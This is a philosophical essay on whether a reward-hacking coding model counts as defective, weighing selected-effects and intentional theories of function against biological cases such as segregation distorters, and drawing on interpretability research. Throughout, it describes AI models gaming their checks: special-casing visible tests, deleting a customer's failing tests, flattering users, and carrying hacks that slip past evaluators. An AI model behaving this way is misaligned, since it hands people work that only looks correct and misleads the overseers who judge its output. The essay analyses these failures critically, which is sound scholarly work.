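They allow this kind of comparison for cameras. If every camera of one type failed to take pictures, they say, one could call the type dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, a reward-hacking model can be dysfunctional compared with coding models in general. So the claim that software can't dysfunction is plausible only when we compare identical copies.

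Other philosophers disagree about whether design errors can count as malfunctions. Baker thinks they can. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, argues that a programmer's error can't make a physically sound machine miscompute. On his view, a computer that correctly runs a reward-hacking model has not miscomputed. That seems right about the computer, but a customer's complaint is about the model.

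de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind the argument that all software failures come from either hardware or design. One is that software engineers completely control what a machine does. The other is that software is self-contained. They reply that modern software is too complex for engineers to find every fault, and that many people and other programs contribute to creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary even if the hardware works and nobody has made a design error.

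Both assumptions are even less plausible for trained models. Developers don't choose the individual weights, and the same weights can behave differently with different instructions or tools. But even if software can malfunction, we can't call a reward hack a malfunction until we know what the model was supposed to do.

### What counts as a model's design

To call a reward hacker badly designed, we also have to say what its design is. Nobody wrote its weights to a specification, so several things could count as its design, and where the fault lies depends on which one we choose.

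| What we treat as the design | Does the hacking model match it? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, by definition | Nowhere |
| The training recipe | Usually | In the recipe, or in one unlucky training run |
| The reward function | Yes, if the hack scores well | In the reward function |
| A written behaviour specification | No | In the model, and in the training that failed to make it comply |

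*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek 2017) presents a similar disagreement as a classroom dialogue. In 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, because it had picked up what some Ukrainians called Russia after the annexation of Crimea. One pupil says that this wasn't an error, since the system followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Another says that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, which the first pupil calls a marketing slogan.

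#### The weights

If the weights are the design, every undamaged copy matches it whatever it does, so nothing the model does can count as a defect. If accidental damage stopped one copy from special-casing, so that it wrote general solutions instead, that copy would be the only faulty one by this standard, even though it would be the only one its developers wanted. The weights are better understood as the product that needs judging.

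#### The training recipe

The recipe includes the training data, the network's architecture, the loss or reward, and the settings of the training program. Developers do choose these, so the recipe is more like an engineer's plan. But as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, specifying the data, losses and architecture doesn't fully specify the resulting model.

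This creates a kind of dysfunction that copying programs doesn't. Suppose a developer runs the same training recipe ten times, randomly reordering the problems each time, and only one of the ten models learns to hack. If we treat the recipe as the type and the models as its tokens, the hacking model is less reliable than one can expect of its type, which is how Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction. Every copy of it that customers receive dysfunctions too. The example is plausible because Deng and colleagues found that the order of the problems affected when hacking took over. If all ten models hacked, the fault would be in the recipe.

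#### The reward function

If the reward function is the design, a model that special-cases the visible tests has followed it correctly, and the fault belongs to whoever wrote the tests. A pupil in Petricek's dialogue reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary programming. The class has distinguished *slips*, such as typing errors, from *failures*, in which someone has the right idea but encodes it badly, and *mistakes*, in which someone thinks through the specification wrongly. The pupil observes that if the tests are the specification, only slips and mistakes remain. Applied to reward hacking, this view would class the hack as a mistake in the tests.

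This is often a useful diagnosis, but there may be more than one fault. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a system of three models that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One model had detected a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. Another wrote the strange caption, and a third chose it from 500 candidates. Any of the three could have prevented the error. With a different photograph, correcting the first model's output made the final caption worse.

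Reward hacks can have several causes too. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B hacked only when it had examples to imitate and was also rewarded for hacking, so neither the examples nor the reward function was solely at fault.

#### A written specification

Kästner and colleagues argue that blame is hard to assign because there is no specification. A tax program is either right or wrong for each taxpayer, and a single wrong return shows a bug. Developers use machine learning for captions because they can't write down what makes a caption good, and they expect some captions to be poor. In *From Coding To Curing*, Angius and Plebe (2023) go further and argue that we can't assess trained models for correctness, only for how well they perform in experiments.

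That conclusion seems too strong for the coding example. A program that is supposed to sort addresses either sorts them or doesn't, even if nobody has specified how the model should respond to every request. Developers also now write general specifications for their models' behaviour, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target, which the company uses to train and evaluate models. In OpenAI's tests, its later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s.

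With a written specification, we can say that a model falls short even if every copy behaves identically. A specification states what the model should do, while a design is a plan for making something that does it. Floridi and colleagues distinguish the two and call a design correct if it allows any token (an individual artefact of that design) to do what the specification requires. For trained models, the most natural division is to treat the behaviour specification as the standard, the training recipe (including the reward function) as the design, and the weights as the product. On this division, a model that hacks because its recipe rewarded hacking is badly designed.

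This verdict still depends on people's purposes, since researchers who study reward hacking may want a recipe that produces it. The engineer's view therefore relies on the developers' intentions too, but uses them to judge the recipe instead of the finished model. It is compatible with the selected-effects view, because a bad recipe can produce a hack whose function is to raise measured reward.

The standard can also change after training. OpenAI notes that some of the improvement in its newer models' scores is expected, because it has revised the Model Spec since training the older ones. An old model can therefore fall further short of the current specification even though its weights haven't changed, and it would be odd to say that it had developed a malfunction.

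### Damaged, compressed and faithful copies

Suppose a storage error changes one weight in one copy of the coding model. In a common 32-bit number format, changing one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could easily make the model produce nonsense. Other copies still work, so this copy is dysfunctional in the ordinary sense, and replacing the file fixes it. Floridi and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a scratched CD-ROM corrupts one of a program's instructions, and lean towards blaming the hardware.

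Damage to a system doesn't always make its output unacceptable. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018) defines an error as a fault that leads to an output outside the specification. If the output is still acceptable, the computation has masked the fault. These definitions require a specification, which a trained model may lack, but engineers can use the undamaged model's answers as a substitute, so they can identify damage without deciding what the model is ultimately for.

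A quantized copy is harder to classify. Quantization stores weights less precisely so that a model needs less memory. Suppose a model writes a general solution if a certain sum is above zero and special-cases if it is below. With the original weights, the sum is

0.44 + 0.44 − 0.86 = 0.02,

so the model writes a general solution. Rounding each weight to one decimal place gives

0.4 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1,

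so the quantized copy special-cases. Real networks add up far more numbers, but small rounding errors can change their answers in the same way.

Nothing is wrong with the hardware, and the rounding program did what its programmers wanted. If the type is the exact set of weights, the quantized copy belongs to a new type and can't be a faulty token of the old one. If the type is the model that the developer advertises under a certain name, the copy is less reliable than the original and may dysfunction. Whether it does also depends on what people can justifiably expect of it. Floridi and colleagues say that a cheap dart gun isn't dysfunctional just because an expensive one is more accurate. Similarly, a developer who warns customers that the quantized copy makes more errors lowers the standard for it, though a warning about errors would hardly cover fake solutions.

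When every copy of a model has the hack, replacing one copy with another does not remove it. Floridi and colleagues say that a manufacturer has to recall a product whose copies all share a fault, rather than merely repair it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users (Willison 2025). The company could go back to an earlier version because the fault was new.

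A fault in how models are trained can also persist after the developer has corrected it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company responded to its models' frequent mentions of goblins by retiring the "Nerdy" personality, removing the reward that favoured mentions of such creatures and filtering the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Every copy of GPT-5.5 had the habit because the fault came from training, not from an error in copying the model.

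### Whether a misaligned assistant is still an assistant

People call a model a "misaligned assistant" if it pursues something other than what its developers and users want. The phrase implies that the model is an assistant, but not every adjective works this way. A small diamond is a diamond, but a fake diamond isn't. Jespersen and Carrara (2013), in *A new logic of technical malfunction*, ask which pattern "malfunctioning" follows. On the *subsective* reading, a malfunctioning corkscrew is still a corkscrew, while on the *privative* reading it isn't, because it can't do what corkscrews do.

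Toyoshima and Jansen point out in *Malfunctioning Artifacts* that the choice depends at least partly on how we define the thing in question. Whether a smartphone that can't make calls is still a smartphone depends on whether smartphones are by definition a kind of telephone. Similarly, a misaligned assistant is still an assistant if we define an assistant as a model that a developer offers for helping people, but it only resembles one if we define an assistant as a model that reliably tries to help.

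The subsective reading suits criticism of a model better. If a reward hacker isn't a coding assistant at all, it can't be a bad one, just as driftwood can't be a defective oar. We could still criticize the developer's description of it, but that wouldn't be a criticism of the model. The subsective reading also fits how these models behave. Unlike a broken corkscrew, which can't open bottles, a model that special-cases a third of its problems may solve the rest honestly, and may be able to solve some of the ones it cheats on.

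Toyoshima and Jansen also discuss a distinction from Jansen's earlier work, between having a malfunction and malfunctioning, that applies to such a model. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug *has a malfunction* even while parked, because it wouldn't start if someone tried. It *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries and it doesn't start. If special-casing counts as a malfunction, a model disposed to do it whenever it sees tests has a malfunction from the day of its release. A customer who never supplies tests might use the model for years without finding out.

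## Selection by developers and buyers of models

Training changes how often a model special-cases tests, but people decide which models to keep. Developers choose which saved version to release, drop models that disappoint them, and build successors on models that customers use. If they keep and copy models because those models write working programs, then selection has also favoured writing working programs. A selected-effects theorist could then agree with a customer that a reward-hacking model has failed.

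Boudry compares this kind of selection with domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Designers, programmers, consumers and regulators all influence which models companies develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs may mate. GPT-4, for example, did not compete with other models in the wild and then produce its own successor. Most breeders wanted friendly dogs, so they stopped aggressive ones from breeding. OpenAI similarly selected against a trained behaviour when it withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update.

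### Choosing which version to keep

Suppose the developer in the coding example saves four versions of the model during one training run, in which the behaviours spread as the replicator equation predicts.

| Time of saving | Attempts that special-case | Average measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 1% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| *t* = 4.1 | 8% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| *t* = 10.2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
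| *t* = 20 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A developer who compares these versions on the visible tests will release the last one, which is almost worthless, while one who checks them on hidden inputs will release the version from *t* = 4.1. The second choice opposes training, which later replaced general solutions with special-casing.

The better version still special-cases in 8 percent of its attempts. The developer selected it *for* its general solutions, and the hacks came with them, much as Sober's toy sorts balls by size and the smallest happen to be green. The developer's choice therefore gives the hacks no function, although training may already have given them one.

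Choosing once among four versions may seem too simple to create functions. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, contrast the one-off sorting of rocks on a beach with the cumulative selection that produced the eye, in which later improvements built on earlier ones. They don't insist that selection be cumulative, because many people would say the peppered moth's dark wings have the function of camouflage, though the colour change was simple. They rely more on Garson's requirement of a population whose members interact.

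Selection among commercial models meets both standards well. It is cumulative when a company builds each new model on the most successful previous one. The models also affect one another's chances of lasting, as *Functions and Populations* (2024) requires, because a customer who switches to one model stops paying for another. Copying is easier to identify here than within a training run, since a successor may start from its predecessor's weights or learn from its outputs. Selection by people is therefore a clearer case of selection than gradient descent.

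Selection by developers and buyers may also be the more recent influence, and recent selection is what determines function on a modern-history view such as Godfrey-Smith's. Training established the hacks in the version from *t* = 4.1 by rewarding them. Once the developer releases that version, its weights stay fixed, and the hacks persist only because customers value the model's honest work. If this continues long enough, the hacks will lose the function that training gave them, as the ostrich's wings lost theirs.

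### Derived proper functions

A lineage of models takes time to build up, but Millikan's theory also allows a new thing to get a function from whatever produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The mechanism that colours its skin has the relational function of producing a colour that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on, so on a green leaf it is supposed to produce green. The green skin then has the function of hiding the chameleon, even if no earlier chameleon was that shade.

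As Roloff defines it, a product has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if

- its producer has two proper functions, F1 and F2;
- the producer performs F2 by first performing F1;
- the producer made the product in at least roughly the way that such producers work when they succeed.

For the chameleon, F1 is producing a matching colour and F2 is hiding the animal. The word "roughly" allows for failure. If the mechanism produces the wrong colour, the skin is still for hiding the chameleon, but hides it badly.

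A training process similarly has the relational function of producing dispositions that suit whatever task the developers set. In the coding example, F1 is to produce dispositions suited to programming, and F2 is to get customers' problems solved. Training produces special-casing by the same method that produces useful dispositions in other runs. If that is close enough to the usual way, special-casing has the derived function of solving problems and fails to perform it. The hack is more like a deformed heart than a healthy heart in bad conditions, because a table of stored answers can't solve a new problem under any conditions.

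Butlin points out that forms of learning have functions of their own. In AI training, these functions come from the people who design it. Those people also reuse methods that have worked, so a training method may have a history of selection too. Whether the method's function comes from its designers' intentions or from that history, a run that produces a reward hacker has failed, even if the hack performs the function that reward gave it.

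#### Are derived functions a second theory?

Justin Garson accepts that derived functions can account for the functions of things that don't reproduce, but regards them as an inelegant addition. In his view, Millikan first denies these things direct functions and then gives them functions of a lesser kind. He also thinks the idea is too limited, since a bee's dance can have new functions only because its parts vary in a few ways, such as angle and speed.

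Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory. Saying that the green skin is for hiding the chameleon on this leaf only redescribes the colouring mechanism's relational function in a particular situation. Anyone who accepts that some mechanisms have relational functions must therefore accept derived functions, and Garson's own theory would have them too. The limits on derived functions depend on the mechanism. People can form a concept of almost anything they come across, including democracy, so the mechanism that forms concepts can give functions to very new products. Training is similarly flexible, because one method can produce a chess player or a programmer.

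#### Addiction and the reward signal

The dispute matters most in a case that closely resembles reward hacking. Normally, when an animal's behaviour leads to something biologically rewarding, such as food, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind that behaviour. Alcohol, nicotine and cocaine cause the release directly, without the rewarding outcome. Garson and Papineau describe the result as a "rogue" selection mechanism, which favours any behaviour that leads to dopamine release. They think drug-seeking has the function of obtaining the drug. They argue that this function can't derive from the evolved learning mechanism, because that mechanism is supposed to generate behaviours that have led to rewarding outcomes.

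They add that the rogue mechanism is also present in ordinary learning. It usually goes unnoticed because food and dopamine occur together, so both mechanisms favour the same behaviour.

In training, the reward number corresponds to dopamine, and solving the problem corresponds to food. While the tests are good, selecting for high scores also selects for solving problems. When the model finds a way to score without solving anything, the hack's function is to raise the score. By Garson and Papineau's reasoning, the hack has no derived function of solving problems.

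Roloff disagrees about addiction, arguing that dopamine strengthens the connections in the usual way and only its source is unusual. That is close enough to normal learning for the resulting behaviour to have derived functions. The theory has to allow for small departures from the normal process, because otherwise it couldn't account for false beliefs. A false belief comes from a process that departs somewhat from the way people form true ones, but it is still a belief, and it fails to perform the function of a belief.

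Roloff's argument is persuasive, because if products of a faulty process had no functions, they could never count as faulty. It is also compatible with the functions that Garson and Papineau describe. Special-casing can have both the function of raising the score and the derived function of solving problems, and perform only the first. But Millikan deliberately leaves the phrase "roughly the way" vague. A run with a few wrong tests is close to a successful one, but a run whose tests reward only hacks may not be.

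A training run can also fail without anything in it being broken. Roloff points out that a coffee machine with no coffee in it can't do its job but isn't malfunctioning. Bad tests are like the missing coffee if tests are part of the conditions in which training operates, but they are a faulty part of the training process if tests belong to that process.

### Genes that harm their carriers

Biologists know many cases in which selection favours something at one level and opposes it at another. An animal usually has two copies of each gene and passes each copy to half of its offspring. A segregation distorter is a gene that gets into more than half. Buller describes one in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In a male with one copy, the distorter disables the sperm that don't carry it, so 95 to 99 percent of the working sperm do. But males with two copies are sterile or die before they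 can breed.

House mice have a similar block of genes, called the t-haplotype. Males with one copy pass it to 90 to 100 percent of their offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Two copies are lethal or cause sterility, depending on the variant.

A simple calculation shows how far such a gene can spread. Suppose that two copies are always lethal, that mice mate at random, and that male carriers pass the block on 95 percent of the time and female carriers 50 percent of the time. If a share *h* of adults are carriers, 0.95*h* of sperm and 0.5*h* of eggs contain the block. While it is rare, the share of carriers grows by a factor of about 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 in each generation. As it becomes common, more embryos inherit two copies and die. The share of carriers stops changing when

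*h* = 1 − √(1/0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.77.

At that point, the block has spread to most of the population by doing great harm, and 0.95*h* × 0.5*h*, or about 28 percent, of all embryos die.

Real mice are better off, since Presgraves and colleagues report that at most about 30 percent of a population carry the block. Other kinds of selection must therefore be limiting its spread. In *Segregation distortion in a deme structured population*, van Boven (1999) says one of these is selection between local populations, and notes that none of the well-known distorters spreads to every member of a species because they harm individuals so severely.

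In the comparison with AI, the disposition to special-case corresponds to the gene, and the model corresponds to the mouse. Reward makes special-casing more common within the model, as sabotage makes the gene more common among a male's sperm. A developer who drops models that hack plays the role of natural selection, which removes mice with two copies of the gene.

#### Does a distorter have a function?

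A simple selected-effects definition gives the distorter the function of sabotaging sperm, because that effect explains why it still exists. Godfrey-Smith pointed this out in 1994 and thought it was the wrong result, since biologists attribute functions only to traits that are generally helpful. He therefore also required that the trait belong to a larger system and have succeeded under selection by contributing to that system's fitness. Buller thinks other theorists probably intended this too. Neander's definition, for instance, already mentions the fitness of the organism's ancestors.

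Biologists' usage is less clear than Godfrey-Smith suggests. Presgraves and colleagues call distorters selfish and say that distorters don't benefit their bearers. But they also contrast "functional" distorters with ones that mutations have disabled, which suggests that a distorter can work properly by its own standard. Sabotage is perhaps best described as having a function in the gene's lineage but not in the fly's life.

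The added requirement that a trait contribute to the model's fitness would change whether reward hacking counts as proper functioning. A model doesn't reproduce during training, so its fitness can only be its chance of being kept and copied afterwards. If special-casing leads developers to drop a model, it doesn't contribute to that fitness and has no function. The argument that a reward hacker works properly would then fail at its first premise, because selection within training would not be enough to create a function. The hack wouldn't be a malfunction either, since it would have no function to fail to perform. But the model's disposition to write general solutions would have a function, because it helps the model to be kept and copied.

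Selection on whole organisms doesn't always overcome selfish genes. In another fruit fly, *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are female. A second gene, which began as a copy of *Dox*, usually silences it and restores the balance between the sexes. A developer who finds a hack and trains it away has a similar effect to this second gene. By contrast, the Stowers Institute reports that one family of selfish genes in yeast has survived for more than 100 million years, ten times longer than any previously known. Developers may likewise fail to remove a hack, even if they select against it for years.

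### Hacks that nobody detects

People can select against a hack only if they notice it. Charles Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A developer who sees only the measured rewards of the four saved versions will choose the one that nearly always special-cases. If that version's programs pass customers' own quick checks and fail months later, customers may prefer it too. The developer and the market would then favour the same hack that training did, and the company may build its next model on that version.

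Godfrey-Smith's requirement no longer helps, because this hack is part of why the model is kept and copied. It has the function of making programs look as if they work, and it performs that function well. Usefulness is still a selected effect of the model's other work, but only where someone can tell a useful program from one that only looks useful.

A hack may be hardest to detect when it is most widespread. Presgraves and colleagues explain that a distorter can go unnoticed once every member of a population has it, because no unaffected chromosomes remain for it to outcompete. Biologists have discovered some distorters only by crossing animals from different populations. Similarly, if every coding model on the market shared a hack, comparing the models wouldn't reveal it.

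Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will make matters worse, because companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents are most effective against their rivals, and these will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry replies that fierce competition between companies needn't make their products dangerous, since customers decide which products succeed. Air travel became much safer in a competitive industry, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. This is a good reply for harms that customers can see, such as the loss of an aircraft, but they can easily overlook a table of stored answers.

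Detection also improves as developers learn what to look for, which complicates the hack's function. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, argue that selected effects explain a trait poorly when selection changes the conditions the trait faces. They imagine biting flies that evolve to attack whichever coat pattern is most common. Zebras' stripes would then reduce bites only while few animals had them. Reducing bites would still be the stripes' function by the standard definitions, but those definitions would leave out that the stripes work because they are rare.

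Similarly, if developers write a detector for each hack once it becomes common, the hacks that survive will be those still too rare to have a detector. Such a hack may have the function of getting past evaluators, but that function doesn't explain why it has lasted when more common hacks with the same function have disappeared.

### First models and people's intentions

The first model of a new kind has no successful ancestors, so selection among earlier models can't have given it a function. Roloff accepts that the first instance of a trait has no selected-effects function unless something that already had functions produced it. A first coding model can meet that condition if its training process already had functions. But if that process is also new, its functions can come only from the people who designed it.

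In Millikan's theory, the model then gets a derived function from its designers' intention, as a prototype can opener does. This still explains the function by selection, but the relevant history is that of human minds, not models. An intentionalist would assign the model the same function but say that the designers' intention alone is enough to establish it.

Later models raise a similar difficulty, because developers and buyers usually decide what they want and then look for a model that provides it. They favour models that write working programs because they intend to get working programs. A selected-effects theorist who appeals to this selection can therefore call the reward hacker a failure, but mostly for the reason an intentionalist already gave.

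The two accounts still differ when people select without meaning to. Darwin wrote that breeders' selection could be unconscious as well as methodical. Suppose users say they want accurate answers but return more often to a model that flatters them, and a company keeps building on its most popular model without asking why people like it. After several generations, the models flatter because flattery kept users coming back. On the selected-effects theory, keeping users coming back is the function of the flattery, although nobody intended it. A new model that stopped flattering would fail to perform that function, even though it gave users more of the accuracy they had asked for.

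## Which standard should define a defective model

Two people can agree on every fact about a coding model that special-cases its tests and still disagree about whether it is defective, because they judge it by different standards.

- On the *etiological* standard, a model is defective if one of its features fails to do what selection favoured that feature for.
- On the *intentional* standard, a model is defective if it fails to do what people made it or offered it to do.
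- On the *pluralist* standard, a model is never simply defective. It is defective relative to a stated function, which may come from its history or from people's purposes.

A pluralist holds that a model is defective only relative to some standard, just as a train is late only relative to some timetable. The same train can be late by the printed timetable and on time by the revised one.

When developers and buyers also select models, etiological verdicts become more like intentional ones. To keep the two standards distinct, the comparison below counts only training as selection. It also assumes that the developer offers the model as a programmer's assistant, unless otherwise stated.

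### Verdicts on five cases

| Case | Etiological standard | Intentional standard | Pluralist standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded special-casing, and the model special-cases | Not defective | Defective | Defective as a programmer, sound as a test-passer |
| Training rewarded only real solutions, but in deployment the model deletes a customer's failing tests | No verdict, since the deletion has no function of its own | Defective | Defective as a programmer |
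| The reward favoured hacking, but the model solves its problems honestly | Defective if training had built a hacking habit that now fails, otherwise not | Not defective | Sound as a programmer, perhaps defective as a test-passer |
| The designers wanted a model that hacks, and rewarded it for hacking | Not defective | Not defective | Sound as a research subject, defective as a programmer |
| Two models have identical weights and both special-case, one because of a flawed reward and one by imitation | The first is not defective, and the second is disputed | Both defective | Both defective as programmers |

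Whether the honest model is defective by the etiological standard depends on how it became honest. If it never came across the hack in training, only honest programs earned reward. Its honest work then does what training favoured, so it is not defective, even though the tests would have given a hack full marks. Suppose instead that training made the model special-case nearly every problem, and that rounding its weights then disabled the part that recognises test inputs. The model now writes general solutions, and customers are very pleased with them. By the etiological standard it is defective, because a mechanism that was reinforced for passing tests no longer passes them.

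Designers sometimes want bad behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes small language models that researchers trained to have odd habits in order to test methods for detecting them. They gave one model a quirk about Italian food by altering roughly 1.2 percent of the data in one stage of its training. If the quirk disappeared, the model would be defective for their research, even though it would work perfectly well as a chatbot. The etiological and intentional standards agree about such models, which shows that they conflict only where the reward and the designers' purpose differ.

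### Two models with identical weights

The fifth case is easiest to construct with the simple coding model that has one logit for each of its three behaviours. Model A learns by reinforcement from visible tests until it special-cases in 98 percent of its attempts. Model B starts with the same logits but learns by imitating A's attempts, and nobody scores its output. Under the ordinary gradient, both kinds of training leave the sum of the logits unchanged, so if B matches A's probabilities exactly, it also has the same logits. Two models with billions of weights would almost never end up identical in this way, but it is possible.

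Selected-effects theorists disagree about B. On a strict version of the theory, B's hack has no function, because none of B's own attempts earned reward. On Millikan's version, it may have the function of passing tests, because it is a copy of earlier hacks that did so. On Shea's account, the feedback B received favoured matching A, so matching A could be the function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Shea's similar treatment of Swampman, whose internal states have no settled content at first but can acquire it through learning. B's position would change in the same way if its developer later trained it on the visible tests.

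None of this matters to a customer, because A and B are equally likely to produce a table of stored answers given the same input and settings, and the same further training would change both in the same way. It would be strange to send one back and keep the other, so the etiological standard is a poor guide to which models people should accept.

Both models need the same repair, but their histories matter to whoever builds the next model. A's developer has to improve the tests used in training. B's training used no tests, so its developer has to remove hacks from the examples, as Khalifa and colleagues did when they kept Qwen2.5-7B from learning to hack.

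### The argument from explanatory relevance

The 2026 abstract that defines deployment functions, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, gives a general argument against relying on history. It concerns what a network's internal states represent, but it applies just as well to defects. In outline:

1. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, say what a part represents in order to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build more useful models.
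2. For those purposes, they need to know how the part contributes to the tasks people now use the model for.
3. The role that training stabilized may be different.
4. So functions based on present use fit this research better than functions based on training history.

Much interpretability research fits the description. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly. Common measures also need only the finished model. One in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, is the necessity score, which shows how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers disable a part:

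necessity = 1 − (behaviour without the part / behaviour with it).

Researchers can calculate a circuit's necessity for special-casing without knowing how the circuit arose. If a coding model special-cases in 80 percent of its attempts, and in 20 percent once researchers disable the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Researchers can find trained habits without the training record. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model. Their method still uses some of the model's history, though, because it requires the earlier version of the model.

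The abstract's description of these concerns as "largely ahistorical" is less accurate for some of the newest work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape later models among the needs that have changed the priorities of Anthropic's team. Both require some history. But Lindsey adds that investigations of an incident often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a question about its state at the time.

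Others think the field has neglected models' history and should study it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability has mostly described what networks learn, and describes an opportunity to explain how and why those mechanisms form. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) are blunter in *Position*, comparing AI developers to film-makers who put off every problem until after shooting. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a particular answer. If they are right, the second premise describes a habit that researchers should change.

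Reward hacking is also a problem for the argument, because the trained role and the present use differ. In a model that only ever special-cases, the circuit that detects test files has no deployment function relative to writing working programs. Yet the circuit is intricate and does the same thing every time, and a researcher can't explain why it exists without mentioning that it earned reward. The abstract is convincing about what should count as success for a model people use, but much less convincing about what explains the model's parts.

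### Training history as evidence

Elber-Dorozko's work on the brain suggests how both points can be right. Neuroscientists often train a network to do something people can do, such as recognise objects, and compare its activity with a brain's. In one famous case, a network's highest layer predicted about half the variation in neurons' activity in a visual area of monkeys' brains. Some researchers take such matches as evidence that brain and network compute in the same way. Elber-Dorozko argues in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that this is plausible only if the brain's ability also came from a process that optimized it for that task.

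Suppose a scientist who has never seen a light bulb notices that it gives off heat, and uses a radiator as a model of how it does so. Both warm up when connected to electricity, but she has missed that the bulb's heat comes from a mechanism designed to produce light. Similarly, a network that learned only to tell zebras from tigers might label anything black and white a zebra. People don't, because they also had to learn to recognise cats and chessboards.

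An engineer could make the radiator mistake with a coding model. She sees it return correctly sorted lists and looks inside for a sorting method, but the model is a device for matching test inputs, and the sorted lists are a by-product. If she knew that the reward came from a few visible tests, she would look for stored answers first.

Elber-Dorozko argues that history is good evidence about how a system works, and that imaginary cases such as Swampman are no reason to ignore it, since they never happen. Elber-Dorozko does not claim that history defines what a system computes. Two systems with different histories can do the same thing in the same way, as models A and B do. The case for using history as evidence should be even stronger for AI than for brains, because developers can keep a record of a training run, while nobody kept one of human evolution.

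Present structure can mislead researchers who have nothing else to go on. Elber-Dorozko cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simple microprocessor running three video games. They seemed to find transistors dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, although nobody designs chips that way. Biderman and colleagues give an example from AI. Neurons that respond to only one class of image looked like the parts a network uses to recognise that class. But these neurons made networks perform worse, and later work explained them as remnants of early training.

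### Predicting behaviour from what training rewarded

A model's history helps predict what it will do only because nobody can read its weights perfectly. Like a used car's service record, it gives evidence about what is hard to inspect directly.

A rough calculation shows how useful it could be. Suppose half of all coding models trained on weak visible tests end up special-casing, compared with 2 percent of those trained on good hidden tests. Suppose also that a short audit clears every honest model, but wrongly clears 30 percent of those that special-case. An auditor clears one model of each kind. The probability that the model from the weak tests special-cases is still

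(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23,

while for the other model it is

(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.006.

The two models have the same audit results, but the first is nearly forty times as likely to be a reward hacker. If the auditor then learned that they had identical weights, she would have to give them the same probability, because their histories mattered only as evidence about the weights.

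The research company Goodfire has made predictions of this kind about preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that developers have marked as preferred and rejected. According to Ai2, the institute that released the models and data, Goodfire used the pairs to predict which behaviours training would strengthen before anyone had done a full run. One prediction, which no one would have thought to test for, was that the model would become more willing to write stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

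So far, such forecasts predict the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted from the training data that one unintended behaviour would appear in 23 percent of a Qwen model's answers, but after training it appeared in 63 percent. The error was large, though searching the data for suspicious keywords or meanings had given no warning.

Reward is also only one influence on behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, attributes an AI agent's goals to six sources, including the original training data, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. A model's temporary internal state can also affect its behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's rate of reward hacking rose from 5 to 70 percent when researchers altered its internal activity to resemble desperation. The model's training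 history was the same at both rates, so no one could have predicted the difference solely from what training had rewarded.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

Engineers who trace a fault through training have already decided that it is a fault. Preference training made Ai2's Olmo model more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with such a request and the rejected one discouraged it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that one version of the preference data contained 259,922 pairs, so nobody was likely to find the responsible ones by reading. On the etiological standard there was no fault to trace, because the model had learned the compliance that the pairs favoured.

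*No Second Run* (2026) describes a similar search. A model was giving oddly repetitive answers to greetings and common questions, and AI agents traced the problem through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. One cause was a set of instructions for generating artificial training text that had too little variety. The developers rewrote the instructions. They needed the history to find the cause, but they started looking because the answers fell short of their own idea of a good answer.

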